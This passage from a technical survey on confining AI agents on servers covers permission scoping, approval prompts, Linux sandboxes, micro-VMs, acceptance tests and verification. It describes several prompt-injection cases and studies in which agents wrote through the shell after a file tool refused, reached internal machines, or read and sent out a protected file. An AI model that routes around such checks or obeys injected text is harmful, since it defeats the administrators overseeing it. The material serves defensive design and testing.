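
Here wₛ is the sensitivity of scope s, and xₛ is 1 if MiniScope grants the scope and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have, then checks every call against the granted scopes. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

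Zhu and colleagues generated synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They measured how close the permissions came to the minimum, how much delay MiniScope added, and how often users had to confirm a request. When language models chose the permissions instead of MiniScope, proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open-source models reached 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time according to the paper's abstract and 1–7% according to its summary of results. These measures don't include attack success or task completion.

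The plan comes from the agent, which MiniScope treats as untrusted. If an injected instruction changes the plan, MiniScope will find the smallest set of permissions for the attacker's goal, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. An agent can also misuse any tool within an approved scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. If two sets have the same total sensitivity, the formula doesn't determine which to grant.

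MiniScope would be hard to apply directly to system administration because Linux has no comparable set of scopes. Linux capabilities often grant far more than a task needs, so an administrator would have to group a broker's calls by hand.

### Causal gating: hiding risky tools until the task needs them

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) propose risk-aware causal gating, which limits the tools that an agent can see and call at each step. Every tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its level of risk and any authorization it needs. The system searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal, and it offers the model only the next step. It scores each sequence as:

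score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

Each step scores 1 plus λ times its risk, and the system prefers the sequence with the lowest total. Risk is 0 for reading, 1 for a reversible change and 4 for an action that is irreversible, transfers money or affects the outside world. The administrator sets λ to control how strongly the system avoids risk. With λ = 2, a single step with a risk of 4 scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the system prefers any sequence of up to eight zero-risk steps.

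A separate gate hides risky tools until the required authorization is in place. For example, the agent can't send an email until the system has recorded the fact `recipient_confirmed`. If no trusted tool can establish a missing fact, the system keeps the tool hidden and requests outside help.

Iyer and Suresh Babu built a benchmark with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before the agent was authorized to use it. They attacked each of these 80 tasks with three injected instructions. As a worst case, the agent was a simple program that obeyed any injected instruction if the targeted tool was available. The last column counts tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes.

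| Tools available to the agent | Attack success | Tasks completed | Tokens of tool descriptions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 100% | 29,875 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% | 3,414 |
| Tools whose required facts were present | 75% | 100% | 2,464 |
| Next useful tool, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% | 1,252 |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 0% | 100% | 1,350 |

Seven real language models produced the same drop from 25% to 0%. With these models, causal gating used about 17% more tokens than the version that ignored risk, because it sometimes added a confirmation step.

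The zero attack success rate under causal gating follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the system withholds. The 25% rate also reflects the benchmark's design, because 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. In a more informative test, the attacker could use the injected text to forge the authorization fact, and attack success under causal gating returned to 25%.

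The security of this design therefore depends on who can record that fact. In the benchmark, `read_file` establishes `deletion_approved` for a file, and it is a tool the agent can call itself. On a real server, approval to delete a file should come from a person or from a rule that the agent can't influence.

### Elastic least privilege: temporary rights with a price

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that also limits how long an agent holds each right. The agent starts with a small set of baseline rights and can request more within a limit set by its owner, called the envelope. The system grants each additional right for a fixed period, called a lease, and charges the agent's budget for every minute it holds the right. The agent can see these prices and can save budget by returning a right early.

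The cost per minute is:

s × Σ hw

Here w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and h rises with repeated requests. The system never lets an agent combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send something outside, whatever the budget. The multiplier s is 1.5 when the agent has one of these three and 3 when it has two. An expired right still counts toward the combination, because the agent may retain what it read.

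In an example with a failed software build, an agent is charged 1.5 units per minute for read access to a public repository and 12 for read and write access together. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then gets write access for six minutes to repair it. With a small surcharge for the repeated request, the total is 93 units. If the agent had requested both rights for 20 minutes at the start, the total would have been 240.

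In a second example, an injected instruction leads the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for another. The system refuses its attempt to publish the code, because that would complete the forbidden combination. The budget limits what the agent can read, but only the ban on the combination stops it from publishing the code.

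These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration. Parkinson and colleagues have not run the system on a benchmark, so they have not measured its attack success rate, task completion rate or overhead. They don't know whether language models would respond sensibly to the prices. Their guarantees also hold only if every route to a resource passes through the component that issues the rights.

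None of the tests of Progent, MiniScope or causal gating measured what happens when an agent has root access to a real machine. Some of Progent's tests used real agent products and frameworks, but with AgentDojo's simulated tools. MiniScope's tests combined the permission structures of real applications with invented requests. The results are evidence about how well these systems select and check tool calls, but an agent with a shell may be able to bypass the tool layer.

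### Who writes the policy

An administrator knows which files and services matter and can write rules before the agent reads any hostile text. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) takes this approach and warns that an agent without its own managed identity and role-based limits may reach data beyond its intended permissions. But a single policy for every task has to include the rights that the most demanding task needs.

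The user knows the current task but may not understand what a permission allows. Someone who only wants a restart might approve a request to "manage the web service" without realizing that it could also allow configuration changes.

A model can write a new policy for every task within seconds, but *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be more cautious might remove some excess permissions, but it would probably cause more tasks to fail.

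Some designs combine fixed rules with automated decisions about permissions. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines limits for each role, a classifier that infers what the task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations. Progent also lets organizations, developers and users set fixed rules that the model's policy can't override. For a server, the administrator could set the outer limit and the model could propose a smaller set of rights for each task, so a mistake by the model couldn't grant rights beyond that limit.

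### Approval prompts and habit

Many products leave difficult decisions to the user. Zhu and colleagues report that Claude asks for approval of every call to a custom MCP server, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks only about actions it classifies as high-risk. They also report that the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail ask once, during setup. Frequent prompts let the user catch a bad action before it happens, but they interrupt the work and tire the user.

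In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of auto mode, a Claude Code feature that reduces the number of permission prompts. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Anthropic reported that users had approved 93% of these prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But if users weren't really reading the requests and refused 7% at random, they would stop only 7% of the harmful ones, and an attacker who made two attempts would succeed at least once 99.5% of the time.

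Fewer prompts could give users more time for each one. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on the type of user. At those rates, someone who makes 40 requests a day would see about 7 to 24 prompts. Progent needed approval for 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one task can involve several policy updates.

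Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the prompt's explanation from facts the system itself holds, such as the original task and the rights requested, because an injected instruction could control the agent's own explanation. They also suggest combining related requests. In their private-code example, the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a task meant to summarize issues, which looks much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

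### One grant from start to finish

Suppose a website's price page is blank and its administrator asks an agent to fix it. The agent starts with read-only access to nginx's status, recent log lines and the site's files. The outer limit on its privileges also allows it to write to one of the site's data files for up to 15 minutes, if the administrator approves. The limit excludes nginx's configuration, because write access to that could give the agent root privileges.

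The broker's record of the task might look like this:

```
10:00  started   read-only access, task "the price page is blank"
10:06  requested write prices.json for 10 minutes
10:07  granted   by administrator, until 10:17
10:09  wrote     prices.json, previous version saved
10:18  refused   write prices.json: permission expired at 10:17
10:21  refused   write nginx.conf: outside this agent's limit
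```

By 10:06, the agent has found a missing comma in `prices.json`, the file that supplies the page's data. The approval prompt shows the administrator the file name, how long the permission would last, the original task and the proposed change. After approval, the broker confirms that the new file has the right format and a reasonable size, saves the old version and writes the new one. The agent could return the permission then, but keeps it until the permission expires.

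At 10:18, the agent tries to tidy the file's layout. The change may be harmless, but the permission has expired, so the agent would have to request a new one. It then rereads the log, where a visitor has planted a claim that the repair also requires a change to `nginx.conf`. The agent requests permission for that change, and the broker refuses without asking the administrator, who therefore can't approve it out of habit. The refusal stays in the record and may help someone discover the injected text.

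The broker has to perform each write itself for the expiry to work. Linux normally checks a file's permissions when a program opens the file, so a program that already has it open can keep writing after an administrator removes its access. Access tokens may also remain valid after the task ends. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can issue tokens that are limited to named repositories and expire after an hour, but a ten-minute permission would require a way to cancel them sooner or a broker that checks every request.

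*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call and maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. An agent can make only permitted calls and still hold a right long after it has finished using it. Expiry solves that problem, but it doesn't remove what the agent has read from its conversation or saved memory. The harness should therefore discard both when the task ends, and the administrator should change any password the agent has seen.

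## Enforcing and testing the boundary beneath the agent

A grant that expires after ten minutes is useful only if the agent can't cause the same effect by another route. If a broker refuses to change `nginx.conf` but the agent's own account can edit the file from a shell, the refusal doesn't protect the file. The designer must therefore decide where to place each check, then test whether it covers every route.

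### Five places for a check

Suppose an administrator wants to stop an agent from changing `nginx.conf`, and the agent writes and runs a short script that edits the file.

| Place of the check | Information available to the check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None, because the rule is only text in the model's input | The edit succeeds if the model doesn't follow the rule |
| Tool | The tool's name and arguments | A check in the file tool never runs, and a check in the shell tool receives only the command that starts the script |
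| Process | The system calls of the agent's process and of every program it starts | The kernel refuses the edit, whichever of these programs attempts it |
| Kernel | Access to the file by any process on the machine | The kernel refuses the edit, and the rule can also cover programs the agent didn't start |
| Outside a virtual machine | Network traffic and blocks of disk data | The edit changes only the virtual machine's copy of the file |

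Checks at lower layers cover more of the routes an agent could take, but they have less information about what an action means. A file tool can compare an edit with the user's request. The kernel can check only which process is writing to which file, so it can't distinguish a repair the user asked for from sabotage. A monitor outside the virtual machine can read an encrypted message's destination but not its contents.

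*ActPlane* gives the example of a rule requiring an agent to run the tests before saving its changes to a project. The kernel can record which programs ran, but someone has to specify which program counts as the tests. Low-level checks therefore suit effects that no task should cause. Rules that depend on the purpose of an action need a check closer to the task, with the low-level check limiting the damage if the closer one fails.

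Rules in the prompt are the weakest option. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, applied Anderson's three criteria to common agent defenses and found that prompt rules meet none of the criteria. The model may ignore a rule, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify its effect in advance. They judge that a sandbox around the whole agent meets all three. This is generous to sandboxes that rely on the Linux kernel, because they assessed whether the policy can be checked in advance, not whether the code enforcing it is small enough to analyze completely.

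Checks on the text of shell commands are also unreliable. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviews 39 papers, including one that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

### Protection that stops at one tool

*Ring-0 by Default* compares agents with operating systems. "Ring 0" is the processor's most privileged mode, but the title uses it as a metaphor, since anything the model outputs runs with all the user's rights, not the kernel's. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for an equivalent of each in today's agents. They judged that 11 had carried over intact, 14 worked differently, 26 existed without reliable enforcement, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing mechanisms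 were protections, such as limits on memory use.

These counts are less certain than they look because the researchers judged 84 of the mechanisms by reading documentation and designs. "Missing" also means only that the agent itself lacks the mechanism. Linux can still limit the memory of the agent's process from outside, but it can't sensibly divide that memory between two tasks within the agent.

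Li and colleagues obtained stronger evidence from thirteen experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). The experiments tested 25 mechanisms in total. Sixteen results matched the earlier verdicts, seven made the verdict more precise, and two changed it from "missing" to "present but poorly enforced". Each run took place in a fresh container without internet access, and all three agents used the same language model.

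Some runs replaced the model with a script of fixed tool calls, which showed whether the harness would block an action independently of the model's choices. In others, the model chose the actions, usually with five runs per setting. The researchers judged the outcome from the state of the container, not from the agent's report, and counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

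The main finding for a designer is that checks applied to individual tools, not to the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in bypass mode, which turns off approval prompts. In the same mode, a shell command could write there under all three agents. When the model controlled Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four of them after the file tool had refused.

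Network checks had the same gap. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they were contacting, but the shell didn't. With the model in control, Codex CLI reached an internal machine in five of five runs and Gemini CLI in one of five. Claude Code never tried to reach one, so its result reflects the model's choices and doesn't show whether a barrier would have stopped it.

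Starting or stopping another process didn't restore control. In all 45 runs, sub-agents could write outside the project folder exactly when their parent could. Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success, but the process kept running.

Many of these results come from bypass mode, in which the user has deliberately given up some protection. In their normal modes, Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asks for approval. The agents also ran without their interactive interfaces, and later versions may behave differently. Li and colleagues note that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. But a single successful run shows that a route exists, and an administrator who wants to close it needs a rule that applies to the whole process.

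### System-call filters and Landlock

Linux offers two ways to restrict a process without giving it root. One is seccomp, in which the process gives the kernel a small filter program to run on every later system call. The filter receives the call's number and raw argument values, and can allow the call, return an error, stop the process or refer the decision to a separate supervisor program. Any program the process starts inherits the filter and can't remove it.

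Landlock can allow access to one folder and block another, which a seccomp filter can't do because it can't read file names. The process gives the kernel a list of the folders it needs to read or write and permanently gives up access to the rest. The kernel applies these rules after it has worked out which file a name refers to, so changing the name after the check doesn't help an attacker. Landlock can also restrict TCP connections by port number, but it doesn't cover UDP.

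*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines kernel enforcement with a supervisor to sandbox the commands that agents run. The kernel uses Landlock or seccomp to enforce any rule that can be decided before the program starts. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on what happens later, such as whether a program may connect to a particular address.

A supervisor introduces a timing problem because another thread of the program can, for example, change a network address in memory after the supervisor approves it but before the kernel uses it. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so later changes to the program's memory don't affect the connection. Before inspecting a command's arguments, it freezes every thread and process that could alter them. Even so, Wang and Zheng treat a program's name only as a warning sign, because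 hostile code can rename a program or reimplement it.

Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different rights. One stage might read private data without network access, then pass its result to a stage that can use the network but can't open the data files. This limits what a hijacked stage can do directly, but it doesn't control what that stage passes on.

Sandlock adds little overhead. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command on the researchers' workstation. Their comparison gives approximate startup times of 100 milliseconds for the micro-VM Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker, delays that would be noticeable with an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. A Redis database ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, within measurement error. When the supervisor had to handle each network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead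 of 20, which hardly matters for a language model call that takes seconds.

Users of Sandlock must trust the kernel, the supervisor and the program that sets up the sandbox. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, so Heiser's rule of thumb suggests 7 to 21 bugs. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as whether a program could read a file outside its permitted folders, and all ten gave the expected result. The checks covered ordinary use, not attempts to break the sandbox. Wang also works for the company that publishes Sandlock.

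Wang and Zheng also exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock addresses. That is a large exclusion given OpenAI's 948 exploits, because a process in any sandbox of this type still makes calls to the host's kernel. For hostile programs on a machine that several customers share, they recommend a micro-VM.

### Hooks inside the kernel

Landlock is one of several Linux security modules. These modules attach their checks to hooks in the kernel, which run just before the kernel acts on a file, a network connection or another object. AppArmor and SELinux, two older modules, let an administrator set rules for programs across the whole machine.

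A hook checks an operation close to where it takes effect. A program can open a file in many ways, including through a request in io_uring's queue that a system-call filter would miss, and the same hook can check them all. It also checks the actual file rather than a name that may change. This protection still depends on the kernel's developers having placed a hook on every relevant route.

An administrator can write custom checks for these hooks in eBPF, but loading them generally requires root or the Linux capability CAP_BPF. An agent with root may be able to change or remove those checks, so hooks in the agent's own kernel confine it much better when it doesn't have root.

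*ActPlane* uses eBPF to reduce the gap between a task's meaning and the information available to the kernel. The agent declares rules for its task, since it has the most information about the task, and the kernel enforces them on every program the agent starts. This improved compliance, even on indirect routes that tool-call checks can't detect, and increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%.

Letting an agent write its own rules works well against forgetfulness, but an agent under an attacker's control might declare rules that permit the attack. It therefore needs the same fixed outer limit as a model that writes its own policy. Rashidi finds that all the enforcement systems in his survey assume an honest policy author, and none addresses mistakes in writing the policy.

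### gVisor and micro-VMs

One exploitable flaw in the host's kernel can let code escape from an ordinary container. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, therefore recommends gVisor or Kata Containers for agents that run code they generate. It also recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a shared sandbox can carry harmful files or instructions from one user to the next.

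gVisor's substitute kernel runs as an ordinary process, so an attacker first has to find a flaw in it, then get past the seccomp filter around it and attack the host's kernel from there. Users have to trust gVisor's code and the parts of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some depend on details of Linux that gVisor doesn't reproduce.

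With a micro-VM, the processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. A program on the host called a virtual machine monitor provides simple versions of devices such as a disk and a network card. Even an agent with root in the virtual machine has to break out through the monitor, the processor or KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. The main drawbacks are a slower start and the memory needed for a second kernel.

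By its own count, the gVisor project blocked 96% of the serious vulnerabilities in its published record without needing a change. Its yearly figures add up to 105 of 109. Of the other four, three needed a patch and one needed a fix outside gVisor.

This is the project's own account, and its choice of cases favors gVisor. The list covers high-impact flaws that Google highlighted in security bulletins for its Kubernetes service. Most are in Linux, whose code gVisor is designed to avoid. The list is decent evidence that gVisor blocks many known attacks on Linux, but it is little evidence of how many flaws gVisor itself contains. It also includes Januscape, a flaw in KVM that allows an escape from a virtual machine to the host, so a micro-VM isn't an absolute barrier either.

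### Five sandbox products compared

An independent comparison had less clear-cut results. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products for running AI-generated code on one server with their default settings. They counted the system calls each product's filter allows its host process to make, and checked whether sandboxed code could reach 14 features that past exploits have used. They also ran 28 checks for information about the host and counted the vulnerabilities published over two years for each underlying isolation program.

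| Product | Isolation | System calls allowed | Exploited features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Published vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | Micro-VM (Firecracker) | 55 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 84 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| microsandbox | Micro-VM (libkrun) | No filter | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | No filter | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| arrakis | Micro-VM (Cloud Hypervisor) | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, number unknown | 12 | 1 | 2 |

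Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to give an overall ranking, which is reasonable because a sandbox can do well on one measure and badly on another. The micro-VM arrakis leaked almost nothing about the host but had the most reachable features, with 14. One of them was the interface for creating further virtual machines, which an ordinary program inside the sandbox could open. However, the count overstates the risk for micro-VMs, because some of the features belong to the virtual machine's own kernel, and an attacker who exploits one of those still has to escape from the virtual machine.

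The zero for libkrun is also misleading, because the lack of published vulnerabilities may only mean that few people have looked. Its developers have no documented program of fuzzing, which means feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws. gVisor has a continuous public fuzzing program and three published vulnerabilities. None of them let an attacker escape to the host, whereas all four in runc did.

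Settings and updates made as much difference as the type of isolation. Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off several standard protections, and an operator would have to change Daytona's source code to restore them. But its default installation had an up-to-date version of runc. arrakis has a stronger type of isolation, but it had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days. In that time, Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 newer releases, including fixes for two serious flaws that remained in arrakis.

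The comparison assumes one organization running untrusted code on its own server and doesn't cover attacks between customers or leaks through processor timing. Research also offers little help in choosing between a stronger sandbox and tighter permissions, since Rashidi finds that researchers almost never compare the two on the same benchmark.

### Official advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and will later replace the advice with formal guidance. SC Magazine UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* adds that organizations shouldn't rely only on built-in safeguards. Greenberg's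 *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the NCSC's view that an agent isn't ready for use if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

The NCSC also helped write the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), along with agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance tells organizations to anticipate failures and keep checking that their agents remain under control. For repetitive tasks, it suggests considering solutions that may carry less risk than an agent. For example, a ten-line script is enough if a server only needs restarting when it stops responding.

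To follow this advice, an administrator needs evidence that the sandbox contains the agent. A list of settings isn't enough, because those settings may not cover the route the agent takes.

### A shorter tool list and a protected file

Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa (2026), in *Beyond Guardrails*, tested this difference directly. They used OpenClaw, an agent framework, with Nvidia's OpenShell as the sandbox and Nvidia's NemoClaw as the standard setup that combines them. A small language model ran on the same machine. They prepared three configurations, or profiles:

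- **Permissive:** the agent had all its tools.
- **Reduced tools:** the agent lost selected tools for running programs, writing files and using the web, but the environment beneath it stayed open.
- **Hardened:** only root could read a protected file, and the sandbox couldn't reach a test web server.

The agent's task was to inspect a software project. In the adversarial runs, a file in the project contained instructions to read the protected file, which was outside the project folder, and send its contents to the test server. The protected file held a harmless code that was different in every run.

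The researchers also attempted the same effects from inside each profile without going through the model. If one of these attempts succeeded, the environment allowed the effect, even if the agent had no tool for it or happened not to try it.

| | Permissive | Reduced tools | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempts that read the file | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Direct attempts that reached the server | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
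| Agent runs that tried to read the file | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agent runs that obtained the code | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Agent runs that tried to use the network | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Agent runs that reached the server | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Removing tools did not change how often the agent obtained the code. In the hardened profile, the agent tried more often but never succeeded. It completed its legitimate task in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 5 of 10 in each of the other profiles, so there was no sign that the protection interfered with the task.

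The last row shows why Silva and colleagues needed to check effects independently. The agent never reached the server in the reduced-tools profile, but they don't credit the profile with blocking the connection, because direct attempts reached the server every time. Five agent runs did try to use the network, and they may have failed because the agent got the address wrong or a program failed.

They also disregarded the agent's statements about what it had done. The test server recorded every contact, and they counted a theft only if the server received the exact code. This happened once, in the permissive profile, during extra runs that they report separately.

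The study tested only one model, one protected file and one server. The hardened profile blocked exactly the two effects being tested, so its success was expected and doesn't show that the profile is secure in general. The study is still useful as a comparison, because it found several leaks when the only barrier was a shorter list of tools and none when there was a real barrier.

### An acceptance test

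An administrator can use the same method to decide whether an agent is ready to work on a real server. The test begins with effects that the agent must never cause, and each effect needs an observer that the agent can't influence. For the web-server agent, the list might start like this:

| Forbidden effect | Independent observer |
|---|---|
| Reading customer records | A log outside the sandbox of every successful attempt to open a planted record |
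| Changing nginx's configuration | A comparison of the file with a saved copy, made from the host |
| Contacting an address that isn't on the approved list | A test server at such an address that records every connection |
| Leaving a program running after the task | The host's list of processes |

The administrator then works through these steps on a copy of the server that contains no real data:

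1. Cause each effect deliberately in a permissive setup and confirm that the observer records it. Otherwise, a broken observer will look like a perfect sandbox.
2. Attempt each effect from inside the agent's real sandbox, under the same account but without the model. Try every tool, the shell and a sub-agent, because a check may cover only one of them.
3. Run the agent with its model on ordinary tasks, and on tasks that contain planted instructions to cause the forbidden effects.
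4. Put each result into one of four groups: the effect occurred, the system recorded a refusal, the attempt failed for an unknown reason, or the agent made no attempt. Only a recorded refusal is evidence that the boundary works.
5. Repeat the test after every change to the configuration, including updates to the kernel, the sandbox, the harness and the model.

The agent fails the test if any forbidden effect occurs. The administrator should then fix the boundary beneath the agent, because adding a line to the prompt or removing a tool may leave open the route to that effect.

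### What zero failures can show

Suppose the agent completes n runs and the observers record no forbidden effect. If the true chance of failure in each run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

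| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Using a slightly different formula, Silva and colleagues put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 28% after zero leaks in ten runs, so ten clean runs are compatible with a boundary that fails a quarter of the time. An administrator would need about 3,000 clean runs to support a failure rate below 0.001 per task, the figure in the earlier risk model.

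In a test of whether the boundary stops an attempt, only runs in which the agent makes that attempt count toward n. In the hardened profile, the agent tried to read the protected file in only eight of its ten runs, so n is 8 and the upper bound is 31%. If the administrator tests five forbidden effects and wants 95% confidence in all five bounds together, each bound rises to about 4.6/n.

Repeating an identical scripted attempt adds little, because a fixed rule that blocks it once will normally block it again. Scripting attempts through more routes is more useful than increasing n. The formula suits runs in which the model chooses its actions, since those choices can vary between runs.

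The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. An attacker searches for an instruction that works, rather than picking one at random from the administrator's collection, and may need it to work only once. This is Anderson's old objection to break-in exercises, and it holds no matter how many runs are clean. The test can reveal that a boundary is missing or that an update has broken it, but confidence against a determined attacker has to come mainly from the small amount of code and the few rules that someone has checked.

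A configuration change also resets n to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Scripted attempts take little time, so the administrator can repeat all of them before the agent regains access. Runs with the model are slower and cost money, so the administrator may have to accept a weaker bound after a minor update. The record should then state the bound, for example "no protected reads in 300 attempts, upper bound 1%", and the exact versions of the kernel, sandbox, harness and model tested.

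## Auditing the interface and what passes through it

Passing a test shows only that the attempts someone made failed, so a designer also needs to audit the interface itself. Before the agent starts work, an auditor checks whether the interface allows only what it should. Afterwards, an investigator may have to reconstruct what the agent did through it. Both tasks are necessary. Even a flawless broker will restart nginx at the busiest hour if its rules permit that, and only a record can help explain why the agent made the request. If the broker is flawed, a detailed record may show exactly how the agent got root, but only after it has happened.

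### Review, automatic checks and proof

An auditor can have people read the code, run programs that check it, or prove mathematically that it meets a specification.

Human reviewers can notice when the specification itself is wrong, as with the overly broad polkit rule for alice. But reviewers get tired and tend to skim code that looks familiar.

Automatic checks take little enough effort to repeat after every change. Fuzzing covers only the inputs it tries. Static analysis examines the code without running it and can cover every input, but usually only for general properties such as safe use of memory.

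A formal proof can cover every input for any property that someone can state precisely. It takes far more work than the other methods and holds only under its stated assumptions.

### What seL4's proof establishes

The microkernel seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Heiser describes three connected results:

- The kernel's C code implements its specification. This rules out crashes, stack overflows and memory accesses outside the permitted range.
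- The specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability, each of which has its own formal definition.
- The compiled program behaves as the proof assumes the C code behaves. Users therefore don't have to trust the compiler, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of its own.

The proof assumes that the hardware works as its designers describe. An attacker can break that assumption with Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. The proof also doesn't cover information that leaks through the timing of operations.

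The proof also assumes that the startup code and the small amount of assembly code are correct, and it applies only when seL4 runs on a single processor core. The version with stricter control over processor time was still unverified when Heiser wrote, and he expected its proof in 2027. At startup, seL4 gives all free memory to an initial process, which decides what every other process may use. If the administrator mistakenly sets up that process to give the agent a channel to the disk driver, seL4 will let the agent use it.

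seL4's specification covers only the kernel, so file systems, network code and drivers each need their own audit. seL4 controls access with capabilities in Hardy's sense, and Heiser argues that this protects it from confused-deputy attacks. That holds for access the kernel controls, but a broker running on seL4 could still accept a service's name as text and act on that name with the broker's own rights.

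The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 770 lines per person-year. Heiser thinks only a highly reusable program can justify this effort. Smaller programs may take much less effort to prove. In one example system built on LionsOS, an operating system based on seL4, most components have fewer than 500 lines, and early trials suggest that automated tools can verify such components. These trials depend on seL4 to keep other components from interfering. A proof about a 300-line broker on Linux would have to assume that the Linux kernel works correctly.

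### What the eBPF verifier checks

Linux checks eBPF programs with an automatic verifier. *Kops* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier analyzes a program one instruction at a time, using the 123 operations eBPF defines. It accepts the program only if it can establish that the program uses memory safely and eventually ends. It must follow both paths at each branch, so it may reject a safe program with many branches.

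Priya, Besson and colleagues (2025) point out in *BeePL* that the eBPF verifier has no explicit, formal safety specification, only an understanding shared by developers of what makes a program safe. An auditor therefore has no complete standard to check the verifier against. Researchers have found cases where it rejected safe programs and accepted unsafe ones.

One such error involved a program that checked that a 64-bit number wasn't zero, then divided by its lower 32 bits. A number such as 2³⁶ passes that check even though its lower 32 bits are all zero. The verifier wrongly treated the check on the whole number as a check on the lower half. This kind of mismatch could let a program read and write memory it shouldn't reach.

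BeePL is a programming language that prevents such errors before a program reaches the verifier. For example, its compiler adds a test for zero before each division and rejects code that uses a possibly null pointer without checking it first. Priya and colleagues list ten published vulnerabilities that these measures address. However, an agent that can submit compiled eBPF code can bypass BeePL and exploit the verifier directly, so the broker has to accept only BeePL source and compile it itself. Some of BeePL's proofs exist only on paper and have not been checked by computer.

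Even a perfect verifier would accept a scheduler that always picks the agent's own process and leaves all other programs waiting, because each call to the scheduler ends quickly and uses memory safely. The unfairness appears only in the pattern of choices over many calls, which the verifier doesn't assess. Linux restores its default scheduler if a waiting program stalls for too long, but a scheduler could avoid that by giving other programs just enough time. SchedCP therefore adds a separate analysis and a trial run.

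### Kops: new operations under the old checker

An interface usually grows after its first audit, and each addition can undermine that audit. Kops shows how to extend an interface without changing its checker's analysis.

After verification, the kernel translates each eBPF instruction separately into processor instructions. This keeps the translator simple, but the translated code can take almost twice as long to run as ordinary compiled code. For example, rotating the bits of a 64-bit number takes eight eBPF instructions, which become 15 processor instructions, although the processor can do it in one. A smarter translator would produce faster code, but it would add to the trusted computing base, because the verifier never checks the translator's output.

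Kops defines each new operation in two forms, a sequence of ordinary eBPF instructions and a short sequence of processor instructions. When a program that uses the operation loads, the kernel takes these steps:

1. It replaces the new operation with the ordinary eBPF sequence.
2. It runs the verifier's existing analysis on the result.
3. If the program passes, it puts the new operation back.
4. It translates the operation into the fast processor instructions.

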